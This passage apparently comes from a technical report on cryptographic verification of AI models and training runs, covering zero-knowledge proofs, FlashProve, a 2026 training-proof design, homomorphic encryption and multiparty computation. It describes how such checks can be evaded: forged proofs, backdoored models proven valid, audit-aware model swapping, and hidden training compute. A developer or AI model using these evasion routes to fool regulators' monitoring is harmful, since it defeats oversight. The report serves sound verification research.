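The random-audit argument relies on a false answer always failing its check, which requires correct software as well as sound mathematics. *ArkLib*, a Lean library of machine-checked proofs about proof systems, describes such systems as notoriously hard to implement, and a mistake in one can let an attacker forge proofs. zkSecurity, a firm that audits such software, maintains a public collection of reproducible bugs.

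A common fault is the under-constrained circuit, in which a programmer forgets one of the equations that the prover has to satisfy. For example, the rounding step divides 56,088 by 1,000 to get 56, with a remainder of 88. If the programmer forgets to require a remainder between 0 and 999, the prover can claim a result of 50 with a remainder of 6,088, or almost any other result with a remainder to match, and the equation still holds. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because an honest prover always supplies the right remainder.

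Another kind of fault involves the verifier's random numbers. In an interactive proof, the verifier picks them during the exchange. A client who receives a finished proof as a file can't do that, so the prover uses the Fiat–Shamir method and computes each "random" number as a hash of everything it has sent so far. Changing a message also changes the number, so the prover can't fit the message to the number.

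The sumcheck on the four-entry training log shows how a prover can cheat if it can predict the verifier's number. The true total is 80, and an honest prover's first message is the line 50 − 20X. A dishonest prover that wants to claim a total of 70, and knows in advance that the verifier's number will be 3, can send 44 − 18X instead. The values of this line at 0 and 1 are 44 and 26, which add up to 70, and at X = 3 both lines equal −10. The prover can then complete the rest of the exchange honestly, and the verifier accepts the false total. If a programmer forgot to include the line in the hash, every prover could do this.

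In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that a widely used design can fail even without such a slip. They constructed a program that computes the proof system's own hash as it runs, which lets it effectively predict the challenge. They could then produce proofs of false outputs from that program that the system would accept, whichever hash function it used. Security arguments for the Fiat–Shamir method usually treat the hash as a perfectly random function, which, unlike a real hash, a program can't contain.

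The attack requires a program built for the purpose. An attacker has much less opportunity to use one if the verifier accepts only a short, public program, such as the standard calculation for a known model architecture. Verifiers need to be more careful when they let the prover write the program.

To address these risks, Anthropic used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Claude helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team turned to Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The Lean proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties.

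Pogorelec describes two verifiers for FlashProve. One is written in C++ and is fast enough for everyday use. The other is written in Lean and is slow, but a machine-checked proof shows that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two agreed on every test proof. However, an attacker would look for a proof that the tests didn't include, so an auditor would be wise to run the Lean verifier too in a serious dispute.

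Anthropic acknowledges that FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running code aren't guaranteed to match, so people have to compare them by hand. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* explains that a computer can't do this because Lean can show that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions match what their author meant. Checking this by hand for a full protocol can mean reading a thousand lines. It is still worthwhile, since Succinct, which makes proof software, found an error in a protocol this way.

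Succinct's own product shows how much can fall outside a formal proof. In October 2025 the company announced a project with Nethermind to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, which proves that ordinary programs ran correctly. Gunton later found that the project had proved strong properties for parts of the system, but also described known limitations and newly discovered gaps.

The program that produces FlashProve's proofs has not been formally verified. This matters less for the client than for the provider, because a sound verifier rejects a false proof however the prover made it. But if a faulty prover reused the random values that mask the provider's weights, for example, its proofs could reveal information about the weights.

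A proof system's settings can also weaken it. The verifier checks random positions in the committed data, and each check may miss a cheat. An early configuration of FlashProve-Next checked 100 positions, which met the security target only under an unproven assumption about the error-correcting code behind the commitment. The proven bound on a cheat's chance of going undetected was 2⁻⁸³, not the intended 2⁻¹⁰⁶. Song raised the number of positions to 128, which met the target and barely changed the proving time.

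### What a valid proof leaves open

A FlashProve proof ties an answer to a set of weights. If Maverick gets a date wrong, the proof for that answer is still valid. If an answer relies on a web search or another outside tool, the proof can show at most that the model used what the tool returned. Song explicitly leaves the truth of such results out of scope.

The proof also doesn't show that the model is safe. A provider can commit to a model with a hidden backdoor and prove that it gave every answer, including the harmful ones. A safety test linked to the same commitment helps, but only as far as the test can be trusted. Services also add hidden instructions to a customer's request, and a provider could change these after the test without changing the weights. Song's design commits the provider to those instructions too.

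For a treaty, the most important gap is that FlashProve doesn't rule out other work on the same machines. Razzaq writes that Anthropic's proposed uses include letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving answers and letting them require companies to serve only approved models. FlashProve can show that an approved model gave each sampled answer. But Song says a FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation, not which GPU performed it. Another model could also run on the same chips and send its answers somewhere the auditor's list doesn't cover.

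An auditor might try to close this gap by comparing the computing required for the proven answers with the number of chips, but that would need a reliable estimate of how fast the provider's software is. Suppose the declared traffic would keep 90 percent of a data centre's chips busy at the speed of the best public software. If the provider had secretly made its software twice as fast, the same traffic would occupy only 45 percent of the chips. The provider could then use the rest for a secret training run, and every proof would still be valid.

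## A 2026 design for proving a frontier pre-training run

FlashProve shows that random sampling can make proofs of a model's answers practical, and Peigné and colleagues argue that it can do the same for training. Their June 2026 paper is the most detailed reply to the view that zero-knowledge proofs of large training runs are impractical. They blame the methods of earlier systems, which proved every operation in whole-number arithmetic that GPUs don't use for training. Their design instead proves a random sample of the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed.

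The designers estimate that their system would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of pre-training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion weights, and that a deployable prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built it yet. The design also depends on devices that watch the cluster's network, because the proofs alone can't show that the declared run took place on that cluster.

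### Commitments before training

Before training starts, the developer publishes a single hash that fixes the dataset, the initial weights and a specification of the training procedure. The specification lists every operation in a training step, its dimensions, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, and the random seed that assigns examples to steps. Once the hash is public, the developer can't change the declared size of the model or the declared data.

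Baker and colleagues had objected that proofs of training reveal the model's architecture. This design keeps the specification private. A public program takes the specification as a secret input, confirms that it matches the published hash and checks the training. The auditor still learns the number of layers, the training schedule and the rough size of the model.

### Hashes during training

In every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate numbers per layer: the layer's input and output, plus four from attention, the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain. Each link includes the one before it, so nobody can later insert, remove or reorder steps.

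To answer a challenge about a step, the developer needs the weights from that step. One copy takes up about 810 gigabytes. Under the design, the developer keeps the last hundred copies, or 81 terabytes, for about $50,000 a year. At that price, keeping a copy from every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $50 million a year, half of the $100 million that Peigné and colleagues assume for the training itself. So either the auditor must challenge a step before the developer deletes its weights, or the developer must be able to recreate any step exactly from occasional checkpoints.

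The storage estimate also leaves out the two running averages that Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps for every weight. A proof of Adam's updates needs them, and at four bytes each they would make every copy about five times as large.

### A witness on the network

The developer supplies all of these hashes. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that, without an independent witness, the developer could publish consistent hashes for "phantom computations" that never happened. The declared run could then take place on machines abroad while the main cluster trained something else.

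The design therefore puts a witness on the cables between servers. The stronger version uses a network tap that belongs to the auditor. The weaker version uses a programmable network card that signs the traffic it observes, so the auditor has to trust the card's maker and signing key. Servers that train one model together exchange large amounts of data at every step, and the witness hashes those messages. When the auditor samples a number that crossed the network, the proof has to show that the developer's hash and the witness's hash both cover that same number.

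This requires a precise map from the numbers in the model to the bytes on the cable, and no such map exists yet. Nvidia's communication software arranges the bytes differently depending on its settings, and some messages hold partial sums that match no stored number. Peigné and colleagues propose three possible solutions: a modified version of the software, an added layer that makes a standard copy of each message, or a special mode supported by Nvidia.

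The witness also can't observe traffic between GPUs inside one server. The security analysis assumes that the tap tags traffic with a secret key that the developer's side knows and the auditor doesn't. It doesn't cover a compromised tap or one that colludes with the developer.

### The genesis proof

The first proof covers one complete training step, before the chain of hashes begins. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step from the initial weights. The developer then proves that the examples came from the dataset and that the new weights follow from the specification. A full-sized version would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost about $14,000. A smaller batch would cut the cost to around $1,000.

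The genesis proof shows that the specification describes a working procedure that the developer can run. It doesn't show where the initial weights came from. A developer could start from weights produced by a secret earlier run, and every later proof would still be valid, but the operations used to produce those weights would not be counted. Proof-of-learning tested for a fresh random start for the same reason. Peigné and colleagues leave such a check to a later version, which would need an exact public recipe for generating the initial weights.

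### Proofs of sampled steps

During or after training, the auditor picks steps at random and the developer proves parts of them. Before training, the auditor commits to a secret random seed that determines the sample, and reveals it only after the developer can no longer change the chain. If the developer can't produce a sampled value, the auditor counts that as a failure and doesn't draw a replacement.

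The developer first reruns the chosen step on ordinary GPUs, outside the proof. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove an ordinary program ran correctly, then checks selected numbers from the rerun against the published hashes without repeating the whole step. Most of the work is checking matrix products.

The quick test for a matrix product AB = C multiplies both sides by a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. Floating-point arithmetic rounds the two differently, so the test would reject honestly computed results. The design instead recomputes individual entries of C in the same order as the GPU. Each multiply-add takes about 90 equations, and one entry of a typical matrix in Llama 3.1 405B needs 16,384 multiply-adds, or about 1.5 million equations. The matrix has 33.5 million entries, too many to prove, so the auditor samples 4,605.

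The formula from FlashProve's random audits gives these chances of catching a false entry:

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 4,605 samples catch at least one | Samples needed to miss only once in 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 99% | about 46,000 |
| 0.01% | 37% | about 460,000 |

The check is weaker for attention because the design samples only 500 entries. GPUs never store attention's intermediate results, so the prover has to redo much more work for each sampled entry. Sampling 500 entries still catches a 1 percent deviation 99.3 percent of the time.

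Whether small deviations matter depends on the rule. Falsifying one entry in 10,000 saves a developer almost no computing, so it wouldn't help it evade a cap on operations. Small deviations are also hard to repeat undetected. If every matrix had 0.01 percent of its entries wrong, an auditor who sampled ten matrices would have a 99 percent chance of noticing. The design is weakest against a deviation that happens only once. For a rule against hidden backdoors or forbidden data, a single altered step might be enough to do harm.

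Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that checking a sample of steps can miss rare false ones. If the auditor checks 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run and 1 percent of all steps are false, the chance of missing them all is about 4 in 100,000. But if only one step is false, the auditor finds it about 1 percent of the time.

That gap could also let a developer evade a cap on operations. Suppose the developer secretly trains a much better model on other machines and swaps its weights into the declared run at step 50,000. Only that step violates the specification, and everything after it is genuine. A fairly cheap remedy, whose cost the paper doesn't estimate, is to check the weight update at all 100,000 steps. Proving a single operation costs at most about $12, so this would cost up to about $1.2 million, a little over 1 percent of the budget. The developer could still invent the gradient behind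 the update, but Adam limits how far a weight can move in one step, so the swap would take many false steps and would be easier to catch.

### The running operation counter

To enforce a cap on training compute, the developer commits to a maximum number of operations at the start. Each step proof then carries a running total:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t

The proof also has to show that the total number of operations is within the cap. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Over 100,000 steps, that is 3.8 × 10²⁰ per step. Under a cap of 4 × 10²⁵, the developer could prove step 105,263, but no valid proof would exist for the next one. Updating the total and comparing it with the cap adds almost no proving work.

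Strictly, verifying a running total requires a proof of every step, but the design proves only a sample. This is a minor problem in pre-training, where all steps can be the same size, because the total is then the step number multiplied by a constant.

The more important point is that the counter doesn't measure the chips. It calculates the operations from the sizes in the specification, so the auditor has to check that those sizes are true. Peigné and colleagues go through the ways a developer could understate them:

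- **A wider model.** Its weights don't fit the Merkle tree that the specification implies, so opening a single weight exposes it.
- **A deeper model.** The extra layers break the chain of hashes between one layer and the next, and they add traffic for the witness to see.
- **More data.** With twice the declared data, half of the steps use examples that aren't in the committed dataset. Seven random checks would all miss this only once in 128 tries. Hiding 10 percent extra takes 49 checks to catch with 99 percent confidence.
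- **More steps.** The witness counts more rounds of messages than the chain has links.

These checks might cost only $15,000 to $25,000 for the whole run. But all four cases assume that the extra work happens inside the declared run, on machines with a witness. The counter misses operations that went into the initial weights, into weights swapped in from elsewhere, or into other runs. The design also covers only pre-training, so its count would leave out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the California definition includes.

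MIRI's overview of verification argues that even an accurate compute total would not be enough to prevent covert AI development, since it reveals little about what the model is or how anyone uses it. That criticism applies to rules that only cap compute. A law that uses the total to decide which developers must report more needs that other information less.

### Measured and estimated costs

Only the overhead of making the arithmetic repeatable was measured on whole training steps, and the model used was about 58 times smaller than the target model.

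| Item | Cost as a share of training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight Llama model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program; a simpler one added 1.6–3.3% |
| Proofs of sampled steps | about 0.33% | Estimate from assumed proving speeds |
| Storing weights from 100 steps | under 0.1% | Estimate; excludes the optimizer's averages |
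| Network witness | Not in the total | The auditor or a third party would pay for the hardware |

With the simpler hashing program, the total would be about 3 to 12 percent instead of 2 to 10. The proving estimate assumes that a GPU can handle a million equations a second, which Peigné and colleagues say may be optimistic. It also assumes that each multiplication and addition takes 90 equations, though the true number could be from 50 to 150. Even if proving took ten times as much computing as they expect, it would be about 3 percent of the budget.

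Sampling explains most of the difference between this design's cost and the $50 trillion implied by Baker and colleagues' overhead. Most of the saving from sampling comes from checking only a few thousand entries per matrix, and the rest comes from proving very few complete steps. At $14,000 a step, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training.

The 0.33 percent covers complete proofs of ten steps, 500 proofs of part of a layer, 100 proofs of six consecutive layers and 10,000 proofs of single operations. That mix is enough to catch a developer who falsified 1 percent of the steps entirely, but it is much less reliable when the falsified part is small. A step has about 2,600 matrix operations, and if 1 percent of the steps each contained one false operation, the mix would find one only about 17 percent of the time. Complete proofs of 1,000 steps would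 make detection nearly certain, but they would cost $14 million, more than the upper estimate for everything else.

### Making large training runs repeatable

The design needs every rerun to match the original bit for bit. This removes the tolerance that forgers exploited in proof-of-learning, but it usually slows training. The main obstacle is the backward pass of attention. Hundreds of groups of threads each compute part of a gradient and add it to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order of these additions varies from run to run, so the rounding does too. The standard remedy is to make the groups add their parts in a fixed order.

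The slowdown grows with the length of the text. Peigné and colleagues measured 1.6 percent for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent for 4,096 and 8.2 percent for 8,192. For the attention calculation alone, it was between 23 and 82 percent. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found losses of up to 37.9 percent with another widely used attention program. It sped up that program's repeatable mode by as much as 1.28 times by rescheduling the work so that fewer threads have to wait.

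*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) avoids the waiting. The program chooses a grid of evenly spaced values in advance, and each thread group rounds its part of the gradient to that grid before adding it. Each part is then a whole number of grid steps, and whole numbers give the same sum in any order. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can round 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 to 100 or 101, depending on the order of addition. Counted in tenths, the sum is 1,000 + 4 + 4, which is always 1,008. On an H100, Achanta's repeatable backward pass ran 5% faster than the fastest ordinary one.

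This appears to solve one of the thirteen open problems, which asks for a repeatable attention program with less than 5 percent overhead. Matrix multiplication adds about 0.8 percent, so the design's total overhead could fall to around 2 percent for some runs. The proofs would then have to reproduce the new program's rounding.

Some developers may already use repeatable training because it makes faults easier to trace. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that repeatable training is "increasingly adopted as a standard practice for industry". For developers who already use it, the extra overhead would be mainly the hashing.

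Other ways of dividing up the work are harder to make repeatable. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs in a server split each matrix operation and then add up their partial results. The repeatable ways of doing that addition cut the speed of communication between the GPUs by 64 or 89 percent. Peigné and colleagues think the 64 percent cut could add 6 to 10 percent to the time of a training step, though the effect may be smaller if the GPUs can calculate while they communicate. The headline estimate leaves out this slowdown, although frontier runs typically use tensor parallelism. The researchers propose writing a custom program to do the addition repeatably.

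Chips also make silent errors. Peigné and colleagues cite rates of one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size. At the upper end, 1 percent of the steps in a 100,000-step run would contain a hardware error. Most would affect too few numbers for sampling to detect, but the auditor would need a way to tell a fault from cheating, because otherwise a developer caught cheating could blame the hardware.

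### What the design doesn't cover

The design applies to dense pre-training, in which every token passes through all of the model's weights. It excludes four things that are common in frontier development:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** The developer would also have to commit to the model's choice of weights for each token, and those choices change the layout of the traffic that the witness records.
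- **Reinforcement learning.** The model generates its own training examples, so a proof has to cover how it generated and scored them. Peigné and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed rule can do the scoring.
- **Training across several data centres.** Different organisations may control different parts of the network, which makes it harder to put a witness on every link.
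- **Traffic inside a server.** Watching it would probably take attestation by the GPUs themselves, and current chips don't offer a suitable way to do this.

They say these could be added without a new design. The system would need the additions for mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which many leading developers use, before it could cover most of the runs a treaty would concern.

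The largest technical risk is the backward pass. Sun and colleagues' zkDL system proved complete training steps, including the backward pass, for a network with 10 million weights. This conflicts with the outlook section of the paper by Peigné and colleagues, where they write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with a million or more weights. They mention zkDL elsewhere in the paper.

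The detailed problem statement resolves the conflict. The problem requires a proof covering a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, whose gradients match the GPU's floating-point results exactly. zkDL doesn't meet that test because it proved an image classifier in whole-number arithmetic. The sentence in the outlook is therefore wrong as written, but the narrower claim is consistent with the earlier systems. The test is also a modest first goal, since Llama 3.1 405B has about 400,000 times as many weights as the test's transformer. Peigné and colleagues say that finding a fundamental obstacle here would mean redesigning the protocol.

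The proofs also rest on software that may contain mistakes. The design uses a general-purpose virtual machine with eight added circuits for common operations, and each type of GPU would need its own hand-built versions of some of these circuits. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) reports that nobody has formally verified any such virtual machine from end to end, and that developers sometimes release several new versions a year, which can make earlier verification outdated.

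### Responses so far

Few researchers have responded to the design in detail. One of the main things Peigné and colleagues need to do is reproduce a GPU's order of rounding inside a proof, which MIRI's overview calls "an open, intricate problem".

There is some evidence that it is possible. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced the output of language models exactly, using software that imitates several types of Nvidia GPU, without slowing down the original calculation. Cankaya, who also wrote MIRI's overview, did this for models answering requests, which involves no backward pass, and did not run the software inside a proof. How much extra work that would add is unknown.

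*Training Witnesses* describes an implemented system that, like the design of Peigné and colleagues, commits to every step and checks a random few. It reports that this made training up to 19 percent slower and used up to 11 percent more memory on a model with 2 billion weights. The fast version relies on a scrambled program that runs beside the training and signs the record. It assumes that a dishonest developer can't imitate or alter that program, which is doubtful when the developer owns the data centre. The more secure version replaces the program with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which would be slower.

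Wang has applied on Manifund for funding to continue work on the design by developing proofs of operation counts (*Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, 2026). If the project fails, Wang expects the most likely reason to be that it found only protocols that are secure but too expensive, or affordable but open to attack. In that case, Wang hopes to map the trade-off between security and cost, and perhaps to prove that some combinations are impossible.

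## Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation: private is not the same as verified

Proposals for verifying AI often list homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation next to zero-knowledge proofs, but these two tools are for keeping data secret while somebody computes on it. Neither one, in its basic form, gives a verifier any reason to believe the result.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a developer's unreleased model helps people who ask how to make a pathogen. The regulator has written 1,000 test questions and keeps them secret, because a developer who saw them could train the model to refuse exactly those. The developer keeps the model's weights secret. The regulator should get a score without either side learning the other's secret.

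### Computing on encrypted questions

*FESC* (2026), a system for running language models on encrypted text, defines homomorphic encryption in one line:

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) ≈ f(x).

In the audit, the regulator encrypts a question x and sends it to the developer. The developer applies the model f to the encrypted question without decrypting it. The regulator decrypts the result and gets roughly the model's answer to x.

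A toy version shows how this is possible. The regulator's secret key is 1009. To encrypt a digit, the regulator adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1009, so 3 might become 3 + 20 + 7,063 = 7,086, and 2 might become 2 + 10 + 5,045 = 5,057. To decrypt, the regulator divides by 1009 and keeps the last digit of the remainder. The developer, who doesn't know the key, can now do arithmetic:

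- The sum of the two encrypted numbers is 12,143. The remainder is 35, which decrypts to 5.
- Their product is 35,833,902. The remainder is 276, which decrypts to 6.

Anyone could guess a key this small. Real schemes use polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients, but as in the toy example, the remainder grows with every multiplication. If the developer multiplies by the encrypted 2 again, the remainder should be 3312, but it wraps around at 1009 to become 285, which decrypts to 5 instead of 2. Real schemes prevent this by regularly refreshing the encrypted numbers, a step called bootstrapping that takes up much of the running time.

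Encrypted arithmetic also cannot directly compute functions such as softmax, so designers replace them with polynomials that are accurate only over a certain range. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose those ranges from ordinary text and added safety margins and out-of-range checks, because some inputs may still fall outside them. Safety testers deliberately send strange inputs, so the regulator should expect some of the 1,000 answers to fail.

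### The wrong model also gives a valid answer

Suppose the developer's model is a single weight, 2, and the agreed computation is to multiply the regulator's number by it. The regulator's number is 3, encrypted as 7,086. If the developer multiplies 7,086 by 2, as agreed, the regulator decrypts the result and gets 6. If the developer multiplies by 3 instead, the regulator gets 9 and can't tell from the result that it is wrong. The same property that lets the developer compute the agreed function on encrypted data also lets it compute any other function.

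Designers of these systems are open about this. Fan and colleagues assume a server that may try to learn the user's question but follows the protocol, which excludes a server that cheats. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) calls this the "standard honest-but-curious threat model". The assumption is sensible for a hospital that rents a cloud service, since the service gains little from giving wrong answers, but a developer under audit may gain a lot from giving them.

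Encrypting an auditor's questions prevents one kind of cheating, because a developer who can't read the questions can't prepare special answers to them. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recall the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. But ordinary customers don't send encrypted questions, so the developer can recognize the audit and could use a more cautious model throughout it.

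The developer's weights aren't safe either. Fan and colleagues treat them as public. In their system the user also performs the first step of the model, turning tokens into lists of numbers, so a regulator in that role would need that part of the model. The results can also leak information about the weights. In the toy example, the regulator made the remainder 23 when it encrypted the 3. An honest developer sends back 14,172, which has a remainder of 46, so the regulator can see that the weight is 2. A real developer would have to add random noise to its results to hide this.

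### Splitting the secrets into shares

Secure multiparty computation can use random shares in place of encryption. Working modulo 97, the regulator splits its secret number, 3, into 50 and 50, which add up to 100, or 3 modulo 97. The developer splits its secret weight, 2, into 60 and 39. Each side keeps one share of its own number and sends the other share across. A single share could belong to any number, so neither side learns anything from the share it receives. To add the two secrets, one side computes 50 + 60 = 13 and the other computes 50 + 39 = 89. These results add up to 102, or 5 modulo 97.

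Multiplying takes more work. Before the audit, the two sides prepare shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product. With the regulator's number x and the weight w, they then reveal x − a and w − b, which look random to both of them, and use

xw = ab + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b).

With a = 10 and b = 20, the right side is 200 − 140 − 180 + 126 = 6. Each side can work out its own share of that sum. The two sides must exchange messages whenever they multiply two secret values, and Fan and colleagues name communication as the main source of overhead in these systems.

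This protocol is secure only against curious parties, who follow the steps and study whatever they see. A cheating developer can add 1 to its share at the end, and the regulator will read 7 instead of 6.

Protocols that are secure against cheating parties attach a tag to every shared value. The tag is the value multiplied by a secret number that neither side knows, because each holds only a share of it. If that number is 11, the value 6 has the tag 66. A developer who raises the value to 7 must also raise the tag by 11, but can only guess that number. With arithmetic modulo 97, the guess succeeds about once in 97 tries, and real protocols use much larger numbers.

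A multiparty computation protocol is as good as a trusted outsider who takes both sides' inputs, computes the agreed function and announces the result. But that outsider would accept whatever weights the developer handed over, so a developer can enter a decoy model and the protocol will correctly compute the decoy's score. The two sides can fix this by having the agreed function check the weights against a published commitment. Someone then has to show that the committed model is the one the public uses, using proofs of which model gave an answer. A commitment doesn't help verify facts from outside the computation, such as the number of operations used in training. If the function took that number as an input, the developer could enter any number.

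The regulator could also misbehave. In the toy example, a regulator who enters 1 instead of a real question gets the weight as the answer, without breaking any rule. The agreed function should therefore release only the total score.

Many systems have two separately owned servers run the computation instead of the client and the model's owner. Each server holds only a share of the data, but if they pool their shares, they can read everything. It is easier to trust rival governments not to do this than most pairs of companies, which is a point in favour of using this method under a treaty.

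### What private computation costs

Homomorphic encryption of language models has become much faster. Fan and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on an encrypted text of 128 tokens in 366 seconds on one H100 chip. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds in the same setting. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

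Without encryption, 128 tokens take about 2 trillion operations, or 4 milliseconds at the rate an H100 sustains in training. The 94.5-second run therefore has an overhead of about 23,000x, compared with at most 94x for FlashProve.

An audit needs so little computing that this would still be affordable. If each of the 1,000 questions has 128 tokens and a one-word answer, the audit takes 26 hours on one H100 and costs about $50, assuming the $2 an hour implied by Peigné and colleagues' cost estimates. If the work grew in proportion to the model's size, the same audit of a model with a trillion active weights would take about 3,300 hours and cost $6,600. Long answers need much more computing. If the developer repeated the whole computation for each new token, a single 200-token answer from the small model would take more than five hours.

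SIGMA is a leading system for running language models under multiparty computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues report 22.1 seconds for one pass of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model under a scheme that runs on SIGMA. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the scheme as about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof. It is no longer faster, because FlashProve proves 1,024 tokens of a larger model in about nine seconds.

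*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a two-server protocol that is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and also lets the client check the result, which SIGMA does not allow. It stays secure even if both servers cheat, as long as they don't collude. The servers do no more work than they would for an ordinary answer. The client stores 179 megabytes to use a 70-billion-weight model that would otherwise take up 140 gigabytes.

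*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. When the client wants verification but not privacy, a laptop or desktop gets 7 to 33 tokens a second from a 400-billion-weight Llama 4 model that neither machine could run alone.

Both systems need so little computation because the weights are public. A variant of the random-vector check on matrix products shows why. Suppose the weights are a matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The client picks a secret vector r = (2, 5) and computes rW = (17, 24) once. When a server later claims that W times (1, 1) is (3, 7), the client computes 17 + 24 = 41 and compares it with 2 × 3 + 5 × 7 = 41. It can check later answers without using W again. But somebody has to compute rW honestly and keep r from the server. In the audit, only the developer has W, and a developer who knew r could forge any result. In the protocol of Gupta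 and colleagues, the model's owner posts the checking information along with the weights. This suits a customer who distrusts a hosting company, but it doesn't help a regulator who distrusts the owner.

Training under either method would be far more expensive. At an overhead of 23,000 times, a $100 million training run would cost $2.3 trillion under homomorphic encryption. This is probably too low, because the server in the Llama tests knew the weights, so most multiplications involved only one encrypted number. If the training data were encrypted, the weights would also be encrypted after the first update, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work.

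The 22.1-second figure gives a rough guide to the cost of multiparty computation. If that pass covered 128 tokens, it took about 6,000 times as long as an ordinary one. Running two servers for that much longer would raise the $100 million cost to about $1.2 trillion. The low-overhead two-server protocol wouldn't apply, because it needs public weights and weights learned from secret data can't be public.

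Random sampling makes proofs practical because having a developer prove one randomly chosen answer in 94,000 can deter cheating on the rest. It can't do the same for private training, because encrypting one training example in 94,000 protects only that example.

### The November 2026 lattice results

Homomorphic encryption hides data only while certain mathematical problems stay hard. Both Llama systems use a scheme called CKKS, which relies on Ring-LWE, the problem of solving equations over polynomials with small random errors added. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some versions of this problem. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concluded that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though the attack is impractical for now.

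CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, concerns the US encryption standards, not homomorphic encryption. According to CIRG, the attack needs far more computing than older attacks on those standards, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the smallest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack's advantage appears only when the polynomials are extremely long, while the standards use lengths of 256 to 1,024.

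Homomorphic encryption is more exposed in the long run. You et al. tested bootstrapping with polynomials of length 65,536. If the number of polynomials in each component (the rank) stays fixed, CIRG gives the attack's running time as roughly n raised to the power log n, where n is the length. Going from 256 to 65,536 multiplies the exponent of the running time by only four, while older attacks would multiply it by about 256, other things being equal. The main US standards keep n at 256 and raise the rank to increase security. This helps because the attack's cost also grows exponentially with rank, as Aaronson notes in an update quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. CKKS normally has a rank of one and gains security from longer polynomials, which is where the attack improves most on older ones.

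In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that the attack would need astronomical quantum resources and doesn't weaken unstructured lattices. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, but CIRG agrees on both points. CIRG also mentions separate, slightly faster attacks that ordinary computers can run on structured lattices, and expects the quantum attack to improve. Moving to unstructured lattices would make homomorphic encryption much less efficient, because the polynomial structure lets one encrypted object carry 32,768 numbers at once.

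In the audit, the developer could store the encrypted questions and decrypt them years later. By then the regulator will probably have retired them. Encrypted weights or medical records would stay sensitive for longer.

### Verified but not private

People also mistake verified for private. A sound proof can still reveal information, because soundness and zero knowledge are separate properties. Balan and colleagues point out that proofs without zero knowledge are useful for showing that someone did a public computation correctly, and that the prefix "zk-" marks proofs that also hide their inputs. A rule that required only "a cryptographic proof" would allow either kind.

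Even a true zero-knowledge proof reveals its public statement, which for proofs of training usually includes the training procedure. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that proofs of a model's test score kept the weights secret but revealed the general type of network.

The simplest way for developers to package such proofs is to include one for each test question, together with the model's output, but a rival could train a copy of the model on those outputs. South and colleagues suggest adding a further proof that reveals only the final score, which takes more computing and requires someone to check the scoring code. But the full outputs can be useful to an auditor. A face-recognition system may have a high overall score and still do much worse on women or on people with darker skin, and a single proven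 score would hide this.

### Getting both at once

A zero-knowledge proof can verify a committed model's score without revealing the weights. South and colleagues produced such proofs for small models, including image classifiers and a small language model. However, the developer has to see the audit questions to run the model on them, so the regulator will need new ones for the next audit.

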